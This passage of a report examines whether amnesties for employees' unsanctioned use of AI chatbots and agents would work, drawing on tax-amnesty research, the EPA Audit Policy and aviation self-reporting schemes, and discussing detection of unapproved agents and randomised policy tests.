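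This result offers limited reassurance because the study could not have detected a lasting effect. Its equation includes only changes in whether an amnesty was under way, so any effect it finds must reverse when the amnesty ends. Amnesties were also so frequent that businesses may have expected them throughout the period, which would leave no years without that expectation for comparison. The study can't account for changes in enforcement because the province did not release its audit data.

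Indonesia has also repeated its tax amnesties. Indradi's *Repeated Tax Amnesties in Indonesia* found that they had no effect on long-term income tax revenue, but warned that compliance may fall in the short term when taxpayers expect another. The Russian amnesties described earlier also had little effect on total revenue.

These results don't contradict the study of US companies. A loss of $28 million spread over many years would be too small to detect in the revenue of a state that collects several hundred million dollars a year from companies alone. Studies of total revenue can rule out a collapse in compliance, but not a modest decline among people who think they won't be caught.

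Some researchers have found harm in revenue figures too. Shevlin and colleagues report that Luitel and Sobel (2007) studied quarterly revenue from US states and found that repeated amnesties raised less money while they lasted and led to larger losses in the long run. The usual objection, from Mikesell and Ross, is that the cause could run the other way, because states with falling revenue are more likely to hold another amnesty. Other US research had found no long-term damage, but *Is a tax amnesty a good fiscal policy?* (Luitel and Mahar, 2013) reviewed that research and identified statistical pitfalls in it.

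#### Amnesties in the laboratory

Governments often introduce tougher enforcement along with an amnesty, so real revenue figures rarely show the effect of either alone. Experiments can separate them. In 1990 Alm, McKee and Beck published one in which people received income, decided how much to report and faced possible audits. According to Shevlin and colleagues, average compliance fell after an amnesty, rose after an increase in enforcement, and rose more when the same increase accompanied an amnesty.

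This is the clearest evidence that forgiveness can do harm by itself but help when combined with other measures. The experimenters thought compliance fell because participants did not believe the amnesty would be the last. Sanchez Villalba points out that each group had only five members, who may have influenced one another more than taxpayers in a whole country would. Participants in a laboratory also risk only small sums and no disgrace. Field studies have found mixed results on whether the combination works as well outside the laboratory.

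### Making "only once" believable

Governments that hold a tax amnesty usually promise never to repeat it. Leonard and Zeckhauser question this promise: "If it made sense once, why will it not make sense again?" The officials who hold an amnesty also collect the money at once and leave much of the cost to their successors, who then face the same temptation.

In 1983, Massachusetts presented its tax amnesty as a chance that would never return. It kept that promise for almost two decades, then held amnesties in 2002, 2003, 2010 and 2024. A taxpayer who expected no further amnesty would have been right for most of a career after the first one, but for only about a year after the second.

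A long gap between amnesties may sometimes be enough to stop people from waiting for the next one. Lindsey Stepp, who runs New Hampshire's tax department, told The Pew Charitable Trusts that the state's latest amnesty would not discourage compliance, because the previous one was in 2016. Stepp was defending her own department's programme, but the formula above supports her to some extent, since longer gaps make q smaller. Governments have also tried four deliberate ways to discourage waiting.

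#### Early cut-off dates

An early cut-off prevents people from running up new debts after they hear about an amnesty. Indiana's legislators, for example, approved an amnesty in spring 2025. It opened on 15 July 2026 for eight weeks but covered only taxes from 2023 or earlier, so nobody could create a new qualifying debt once the news was public. Ross and Buckwalter found that, among the amnesties they studied, those with a cut-off excluded about the last ten months on average. They found no sign that states had chosen these dates to stop people from delaying payment. The dates usually matched the start of a tax year or quarter, because that made the paperwork easier.

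The drawback is that the state turns away people who fell behind recently for innocent reasons. The drawback would be greater for an employer, because an AI amnesty that covered only breaches more than ten months old would not protect staff who reported last week's leak, which the employer has the best chance of containing.

A cut-off also can't stop people from hoping for a later amnesty. If Indiana holds another in 2036, a tax debt from 2026 will be old enough to qualify.

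#### Excluding past participants

Indiana also barred anyone who had used either of its two previous amnesties. Justin Ross, who co-wrote the study of delayed payments, told Pew that he considered this a positive feature. The rule reduces q to zero for people who have already had a pardon, provided they believe that the state will keep it next time.

But a rule like Indiana's does nothing about people who have never taken part. They can still wait for the next amnesty, and now have a reason to save their one pardon until they have more to confess. The companies in Shevlin and colleagues' study were mostly existing taxpayers responding to amnesties offered to others, so such a rule would not have changed what many of them expected. The rule also leaves repeat offenders with no safe way to come forward. A state may be content to pursue them for the money, but an employer would have to choose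 between punishing an employee's second breach and hearing about it. The employer would also need to keep a list of everyone it had pardoned, which could make the first amnesty less attractive.

#### Stricter enforcement afterwards

Leonard and Zeckhauser consider tougher enforcement essential. Combining it with an amnesty lowers penalties for a short time and then raises them, which gives people a strong reason to come forward now. It also seems fairer than a sudden crackdown on behaviour the state had long ignored. In the earlier table, raising the expected penalty from 10 to 15 lifts the threshold for q from 0.20 to 0.47 when there is no approved tool, so enforcement can offset much of the effect of expected forgiveness.

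Leonard and Zeckhauser's main case is Massachusetts. Before its amnesty, the state seized assets, shut restaurants and hotels, and made some kinds of evasion a felony. It expected at most $20 million from the amnesty but received $85 million from 52,000 applications. It then estimated that people had voluntarily paid $480 million more over two years than they otherwise would have. That estimate came from the department that ran the programme, and nobody can tell how much of the increase would have followed from the enforcement alone. Leonard and Zeckhauser advise caution about the estimate.

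A promise of enforcement can be as hard to believe as a promise of no more amnesties. Sanchez Villalba summarises Stella's (1991) argument that, because audits are expensive and taxpayers can't see how many the government carries out, it is tempted to announce a crackdown and then save the money. Taxpayers know this and, with good reason, discount the announcement. Ross told Pew that states in the 1980s paired amnesties with stiffer penalties and more money for enforcement, but that by the 2000s they mostly wanted quick cash. Shevlin and colleagues add that tax officials often have to run an amnesty with their existing staff, which leaves fewer people for enforcement.

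Massachusetts partly avoided this problem by closing businesses first, so delinquent taxpayers had already seen enforcement and did not have to rely on a forecast of it. An employer could do something similar by starting to monitor AI use before the amnesty ends and telling staff what it is recording.

#### Publicity

James Alm, who has studied amnesties for more than 35 years, told Pew that governments shouldn't hold them. If they do, he said, they should hold only one and publicise the tougher enforcement to follow. He also thought people sometimes overstate the harm amnesties do. Publicity makes a promise more embarrassing to break, since more people will remember it, and brings in people who would otherwise not have heard of the offer.

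Publicising enforcement is safer than publicising forgiveness. Advertising an amnesty shows honest taxpayers that many others have been cheating without getting caught, which adds to their resentment and their doubts about detection. Telling people that this is their last chance may not help much, since in the Dominican experiment that message brought in hardly more debtors than a plain reminder.

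Advance publicity also gives people time to delay payment. Massachusetts gave the public one day's notice of its 1983 amnesty and then kept it open for three months, so people had time to come forward but almost none to delay payment beforehand. The state could have ruled out even that with a cut-off date, but its amnesty was one of the few that did not exclude recent debts.

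## How far the tax findings apply inside an organisation

A tax authority that pardons an evader can still collect the tax, and the debt is worth nearly as much three years later. But if a contracts manager admits that she pasted a supplier agreement into a personal chatbot account three years ago, her firm can have her delete the chat and can warn the supplier, but it can't take the prices back from anyone who has read them. A disclosure is therefore worth less to an employer than to a tax authority, and it loses its value faster. However, the employee also has less to lose by coming forward. The Swiss evader in the earlier example had to pay 20,000 francs to escape an expected loss of 2,000, whereas the manager loses only some reputation. For the same chance of detection, an amnesty for AI use should therefore bring in more disclosures than a tax amnesty.

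Providing an approved tool makes later compliance easier. People who stop evading tax lose the money it saved them, whereas an employee who gives up an unapproved chatbot may get the company version of the same product, so she has less reason to go back to the unapproved one. This is a reason to provide the tool with or without an amnesty.

The fear of being caught that drove the Norwegian and Swiss disclosures is mostly missing from an AI amnesty. Tax audits can look back years, and the largest waves of disclosure came when banks were about to start reporting accounts that evaders had thought were safe. No treaty will oblige a chatbot provider to tell employers what staff typed into personal accounts. The finding that participants in tax amnesties kept complying is also less reassuring here, because a declared bank account stays visible to the tax authority, while an employee who closes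 one personal chatbot account can open another in two minutes.

Employers see their staff every day and can dismiss them. A manager can explain the rule, answer questions about it and notice when a report that used to take two days takes an hour. This should make staff more likely to comply, but it probably makes them less likely to disclose unsanctioned use, because the manager they tell may also decide their next pay rise. A tax official has no say over a taxpayer's career. Staff will also watch what happens to the first colleague who comes forward, and if that person is treated badly, others could stop disclosing.

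Finally, most tax evaders know they owe tax, but the Melbourne survey showed that many employees have broken no clear rule. Forgiving someone who didn't know the rule is unlikely to teach her that breaches go unpunished. But she needs only an explanation, and the word "amnesty" may alarm her if it is the first sign that her employer objects.

The tax results therefore probably overstate both how many employees would come forward and how many would relapse. This assumes that the tools and the rules stay much the same, which is rare with AI.

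### New tools and repeated amnesties

US states that repeated their tax amnesties waited ten years on average and forgave much the same taxes each time, but an employer may face a new kind of AI tool every year. Suppose a firm forgives past chatbot use and supplies an approved chatbot. A year later, staff want agents that can do things the chatbot can't. The policy doesn't mention agents, or forbids them without offering an alternative, and a few hundred people install them anyway. The firm can't discipline them all, and someone argues for another amnesty because the last one went well.

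This is the best reason to worry about AI amnesties. According to Infosecurity Magazine, David Chismon of the NCSC told organisations that they "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools", so gaps of this kind will keep opening.

The earlier formula shows how much the timing matters. With an expected penalty of 10 points and an approved tool that did 70% of the job, breaking the rule was worthwhile only if the chance of a pardon, q, was above 0.76. Suppose a new agent is worth 8 points and the approved chatbot can do only 20% of the agent's work. The agent is then worth 6.4 points more than the chatbot, so the threshold falls to 0.36. If the firm takes three years to discover a breach, q passes 0.36 once employees expect an amnesty about every seven years.

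If a firm held an amnesty every two years to keep up with new tools, q would rise to about 88%. The breach would then be worthwhile for the employee even if disclosing it meant losing 4 points in reputation, because that loss raises the threshold only to 60%. Discovering breaches within a month would solve the problem by keeping q under 6%.

An employer can also leave fewer gaps by writing rules about data and access instead of products. "Client data may go only to services under a company contract" covers future chatbots, and "No software may act through your login without approval" covers future agents. Such rules don't make new tools less tempting, so the employer still has to assess them quickly.

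#### How agents change the problem

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make unapproved technology grow much faster, for three reasons. Agents make it almost free to build a small tool. They install and configure things without waiting for the IT department. And some of what they leave behind, such as an automation that calls a language model, may go on to create more. The paper combines these in a simple model of the number of unapproved scripts, automations and similar items in an organisation:

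next month's stock = (1 − d + s) × this month's stock + new items that agent users create

where d is the share of items that disappear each month, because the organisation removes them or people abandon them, and s is the number of further items that the average existing item produces without human help. If s is larger than d, the stock grows exponentially.

In one of the paper's illustrations, d is 5% and s works out at 10%, so the stock grows by 5% a month before anyone creates anything new, and doubles in about 14 months. If an amnesty led staff to report half of these items and the firm deleted all those reported, the stock would halve but its growth rate would not change. The stock would return to its original level within about 14 months. Removing 15% every month would stop the exponential growth, but the stock would still settle at ten items per employee, ten times the level without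 agents.

The numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis don't suggest that any organisation has reached exponential growth. They know of no measurement of how fast such items reproduce, and a real firm would run out of useful tasks to automate. Evidence on how far agents have spread is mixed. Managers at the 27 Australian infrastructure operators in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* reported no unsanctioned use of agents up to April 2026, although they may not have been able to see it. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half of the developers had installed at least one connector that gives agents access to tools or data.

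Even without exponential growth, agents make an amnesty harder to run. Unlike a tax evader, who knows where the money is, an employee may not know everything her agent installed, so an honest disclosure can be incomplete. The breach can also continue after the pardon. If an agent scheduled a monthly data transfer in February and the amnesty covers breaches up to 1 March, it won't cover the transfer on 1 April, which will run unless the employee remembers to stop it. The terms should therefore give people who report an agent time, and help from the IT department, to find and remove what it left behind.

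#### Detecting unsanctioned agents

Agents often leave traces on company computers, which helps an employer. Canale and Soulis tested their detector on 12 synthetic agents, small programs that imitate the activity of real ones. They ran these on one Windows workstation, along with nine harmless tasks such as installing software packages, and repeated the test five times. The detector caught every agent in most runs and raised no false alarms.

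Two simpler rules, which checked only whether a program ran commands while connected to the internet, each flagged four of the nine harmless tasks. Ordinary developer software does this too, just as agents do, so the detector also checks whether the program is communicating with a known AI service.

Canale and Soulis tested the detector under good conditions. They had corrected it after seeing its mistakes on some of the same tasks, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. Even so, it caught two of the agents in only three runs out of five. In a separate trial, only 38% of scans at random moments found an agent that worked in bursts. If scans are independent, five of them would have about a 90% chance of catching such an agent, so an hourly scan would probably find one that ran all day. It could easily miss one that ran briefly, and it can't detect agents on personal devices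 or in a provider's cloud.

The detector also found leftovers from three uninstalled AI tools on Canale's own workstation. A prompt in a personal chatbot account leaves no comparable trace for the employer to find. An amnesty for agents, announced just before a firm installs a detector, would therefore resemble the Norwegian and Swiss cases more closely than an amnesty for chatbots would.

The detector can also achieve some of what an amnesty does without a pardon. It shows users a notice that lists the unapproved tools and links to the policy, so they can no longer say that nobody told them. The notice returns at every scan until the tool is gone, and dismissing it is recorded but doesn't grant an exemption. The detector doesn't block anything or read prompts or files.

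### Standing channels for prompt reports

An employer could permanently protect people who quickly report their own breaches, instead of announcing occasional amnesties. US regulators have run such schemes for decades. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, which began in 1975, pilots, mechanics and others in aviation report safety problems, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had previously offered immunity only for reports of near collisions in the air, according to the agency's chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run its Audit Policy, for companies that find and report their own environmental violations, since 1995. The current terms of the two schemes come from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and from the EPA.

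| | Aviation Safety Reporting Program | EPA Audit Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 10 days after the violation, or after the person knew or should have known of it | 21 days after discovery, with correction usually within 60 days |
| Benefit | No fine or licence suspension, though the FAA may still record a violation | No penalty for the seriousness of the violation, or 75% off if the company didn't find it through systematic checks |
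| Exclusions | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, lack of competence | Serious actual harm, possible imminent danger, breaches of an existing order |
| Repeat use | None if the FAA has found a violation by the same person in the past five years | None for a similar violation at the same site within three years, or a pattern across sites within five |

The EPA can still collect whatever a company gained by breaking the rule. An employer has no easy equivalent, because it can't take back the hours a chatbot saved and has already benefited from them anyway.

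Pilots send their reports to NASA rather than to the FAA, which could punish them. NASA removes the names and returns the slip that identifies the pilot, who keeps it as proof of having reported in time. The FAA doesn't use the report unless a crime or an accident is involved, though it may act if it learns of the violation from another source. NASA also bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. In a firm, the outside lawyer suggested earlier could take NASA's role.

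#### What studies of the EPA policy found

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations under the Audit Policy and committed to policing themselves later complied better and polluted less. In the working-paper version (Toffel and Short, 2008), they matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not, in the same industries and with identical recent records of inspections, violations and enforcement. They followed both groups from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

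Accidental and other one-time releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20% at the facilities that disclosed, relative to the others, equivalent to about 0.35 fewer releases a year against an earlier average of 1.7. Inspections fell by 17%. But the gains were concentrated among facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. Facilities with recent violations showed no significant improvement, and inspectors didn't visit them any less often.

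This is better evidence than any available on AI amnesties, but it doesn't isolate the effect of forgiveness. The policy also required facilities to look for their own violations and prevent new ones, and a company that chose to disclose may already have decided to improve. For an office, the result suggests that a standing channel would mostly help careful employees become more careful.

The study also covers only the effect on those who disclosed. Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, measured pollution across whole industries in each US state from 1989 to 2003, so their results include companies that never reported anything. Some states had passed laws giving companies immunity from penalties for violations they reported. Others gave "privilege", which generally kept a company's internal audit out of legal proceedings. Privilege tended to reduce both pollution and inspections,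 while sweeping immunity increased both.

An earlier version, *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008), explains how immunity could do this. The larger the penalty for an accident, the more a company gains by preventing one. Suppose £1,000 of maintenance cuts the chance of a spill from 10% to 5%. If the fine for a reported spill is £50,000, the maintenance saves the company £2,500 on average and is worth doing. If the fine is £10,000, it saves only £500 and is not. Full immunity removes the saving from fines. Similarly, an employee who normally takes ten minutes to remove a client's name and prices before using a chatbot could have less reason to do so if she can report any mistake without a penalty.

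States chose their own laws, so other differences between them may explain part of this result. The result still fits the theory of self-reporting well, and it suggests that an employer should protect the report more fully than the breach it discloses. US airlines already have internal programmes that work this way. Under FAA rules quoted by Corporate Compliance Insights, the company can't use an employee's written report to start or support disciplinary action against them, but it can still act on other evidence.

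#### Why a deadline and a repeat limit matter

When a reporting channel is always open, nobody has a reason to wait for an amnesty to be announced. The aviation and EPA schemes also discourage delay, because they protect only those who report within a set time after the breach or its discovery. The US programme for offshore accounts accepted old breaches, so evaders could delay reporting and still qualify. A short deadline also suits data leakage, because a report is most useful in the first few days.

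A permanent promise of amnesty can still lower the expected penalty for breaking the rule, but limiting how often each employee can use it restores most of the deterrent. Suppose the employee in the earlier example enters something sensitive once a month, and the firm forgives one reported breach every three years. The amnesty covers one breach in 36, so her expected penalty falls only from 10 points a year to about 9.7, which is still more than the 8 points the tool is worth to her.

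The aviation scheme's exclusion of deliberate violations would be harder to copy, because people always paste text into chatbots on purpose, while pilots rarely stray into the wrong airspace on purpose. The firm could instead ask whether the employee knew that the material was confidential or that the tool was forbidden, but few would admit it. It would be simpler to protect reports of exposed data and give no protection to anyone who keeps using the tool.

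A channel with a ten-day deadline does not cover leaks that are already more than ten days old when it opens, so an employer might need one opening amnesty for them. The EPA has a comparable arrangement for companies that buy a site and want a "clean start" on violations that began under the previous owner. An employer could likewise give staff thirty days to declare a new kind of tool after the first rule about it takes effect. Because no rule covered the tool before, this would forgive very little and would probably do little to make staff expect forgiveness in future.

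### How an organisation could test the policies

A large employer could find out which of the four policies works best by assigning them at random to different units, such as branches or regional offices. It would record AI use on company devices in the same way in every unit, from about three months before the policies start until a year afterwards, and count disclosures separately. The silent mode of Canale and Soulis's detector would suit the first three months of recording agent use, but the employer would need to tell staff about the monitoring beforehand and, in France, consult the works council.

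The next table gives invented results. Leakage is the number of sensitive prompts a month that 100 staff send to unapproved services.

| Policy | Leakage before | Leakage after a year | Disclosures per 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban alone | 200 | 150 | 1 |
| Amnesty alone | 200 | 140 | 12 |
| Ban with approved tools | 200 | 70 | 1 |
| Amnesty with approved tools | 200 | 60 | 15 |

Leakage falls by 140 prompts under the amnesty with approved tools, but comparison with the ban with approved tools shows that the amnesty accounts for 10 of them. A firm that had tried only the first policy could not make that comparison and might well credit the amnesty with the whole fall.

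The test would have to be large to detect such a small effect. Suppose the change in leakage varies from unit to unit with a standard deviation of 30 prompts. With ten units under each policy, the margin of error on the comparison would be about 28 prompts. Reducing the margin to 10 prompts would take about 70 units per policy, or 280 altogether. Few employers have that many, so several would have to run the same test and pool their results. A smaller employer could still measure the effect of the approved tools, which is much bigger in this example.

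#### Why disclosures can't be the measure of success

The number of disclosures depends on both how many breaches occur and what share of them people report. If a firm had five disclosures from 100 breaches before the amnesty and 30 disclosures after it, disclosures rose sixfold, but breaches could have fallen by 40% to 60, with half reported, or risen by 50% to 150, with a fifth reported.

Aviation has the same difficulty. Reports to the safety programme rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. That rise does not mean that flying became ten times more dangerous or prove that the programme made it safer. Toffel and Short cite government auditors who found in 2004, almost three decades after the reporting programme began, that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating its effectiveness.

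Records from company devices could also mislead. If staff in the ban units moved their AI use to personal phones while staff in the amnesty units did not, the ban would look more effective than it was. An anonymous survey in every unit, with the same questions before and after, would help detect this.

#### Spillover between units

Colleagues talk, so a policy in one unit can change behaviour in another. Suppose the amnesty has no effect on the people it covers, but staff under the ban hear about it, expect one of their own and send 10 more sensitive prompts a month. The amnesty would then appear to reduce leakage by 10 prompts a month, when it had actually raised leakage among staff under the ban. Contact between units can also make approved tools look less effective than they are, because employees without one may ask a friend in another office to run a document through hers.

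The employer can reduce this problem by assigning whole sites that have little contact with one another to either the amnesty or the ban. It could also compare units under the ban that work closely with an amnesty unit to those that don't. If breaches rose only in the units that work closely with an amnesty unit, that would be direct evidence that bystanders expect forgiveness, which no survey of AI use has measured.

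A year may be too short for that expectation to develop, since employees have little reason to think about another amnesty until they want something else that the rules forbid. The best test would be a popular new tool that comes out during the follow-up year and that the firm has not yet approved. If staff in the amnesty units start using it sooner, or in greater numbers, than staff in ban units that have the same approved tools, the amnesty has probably led them to expect another.
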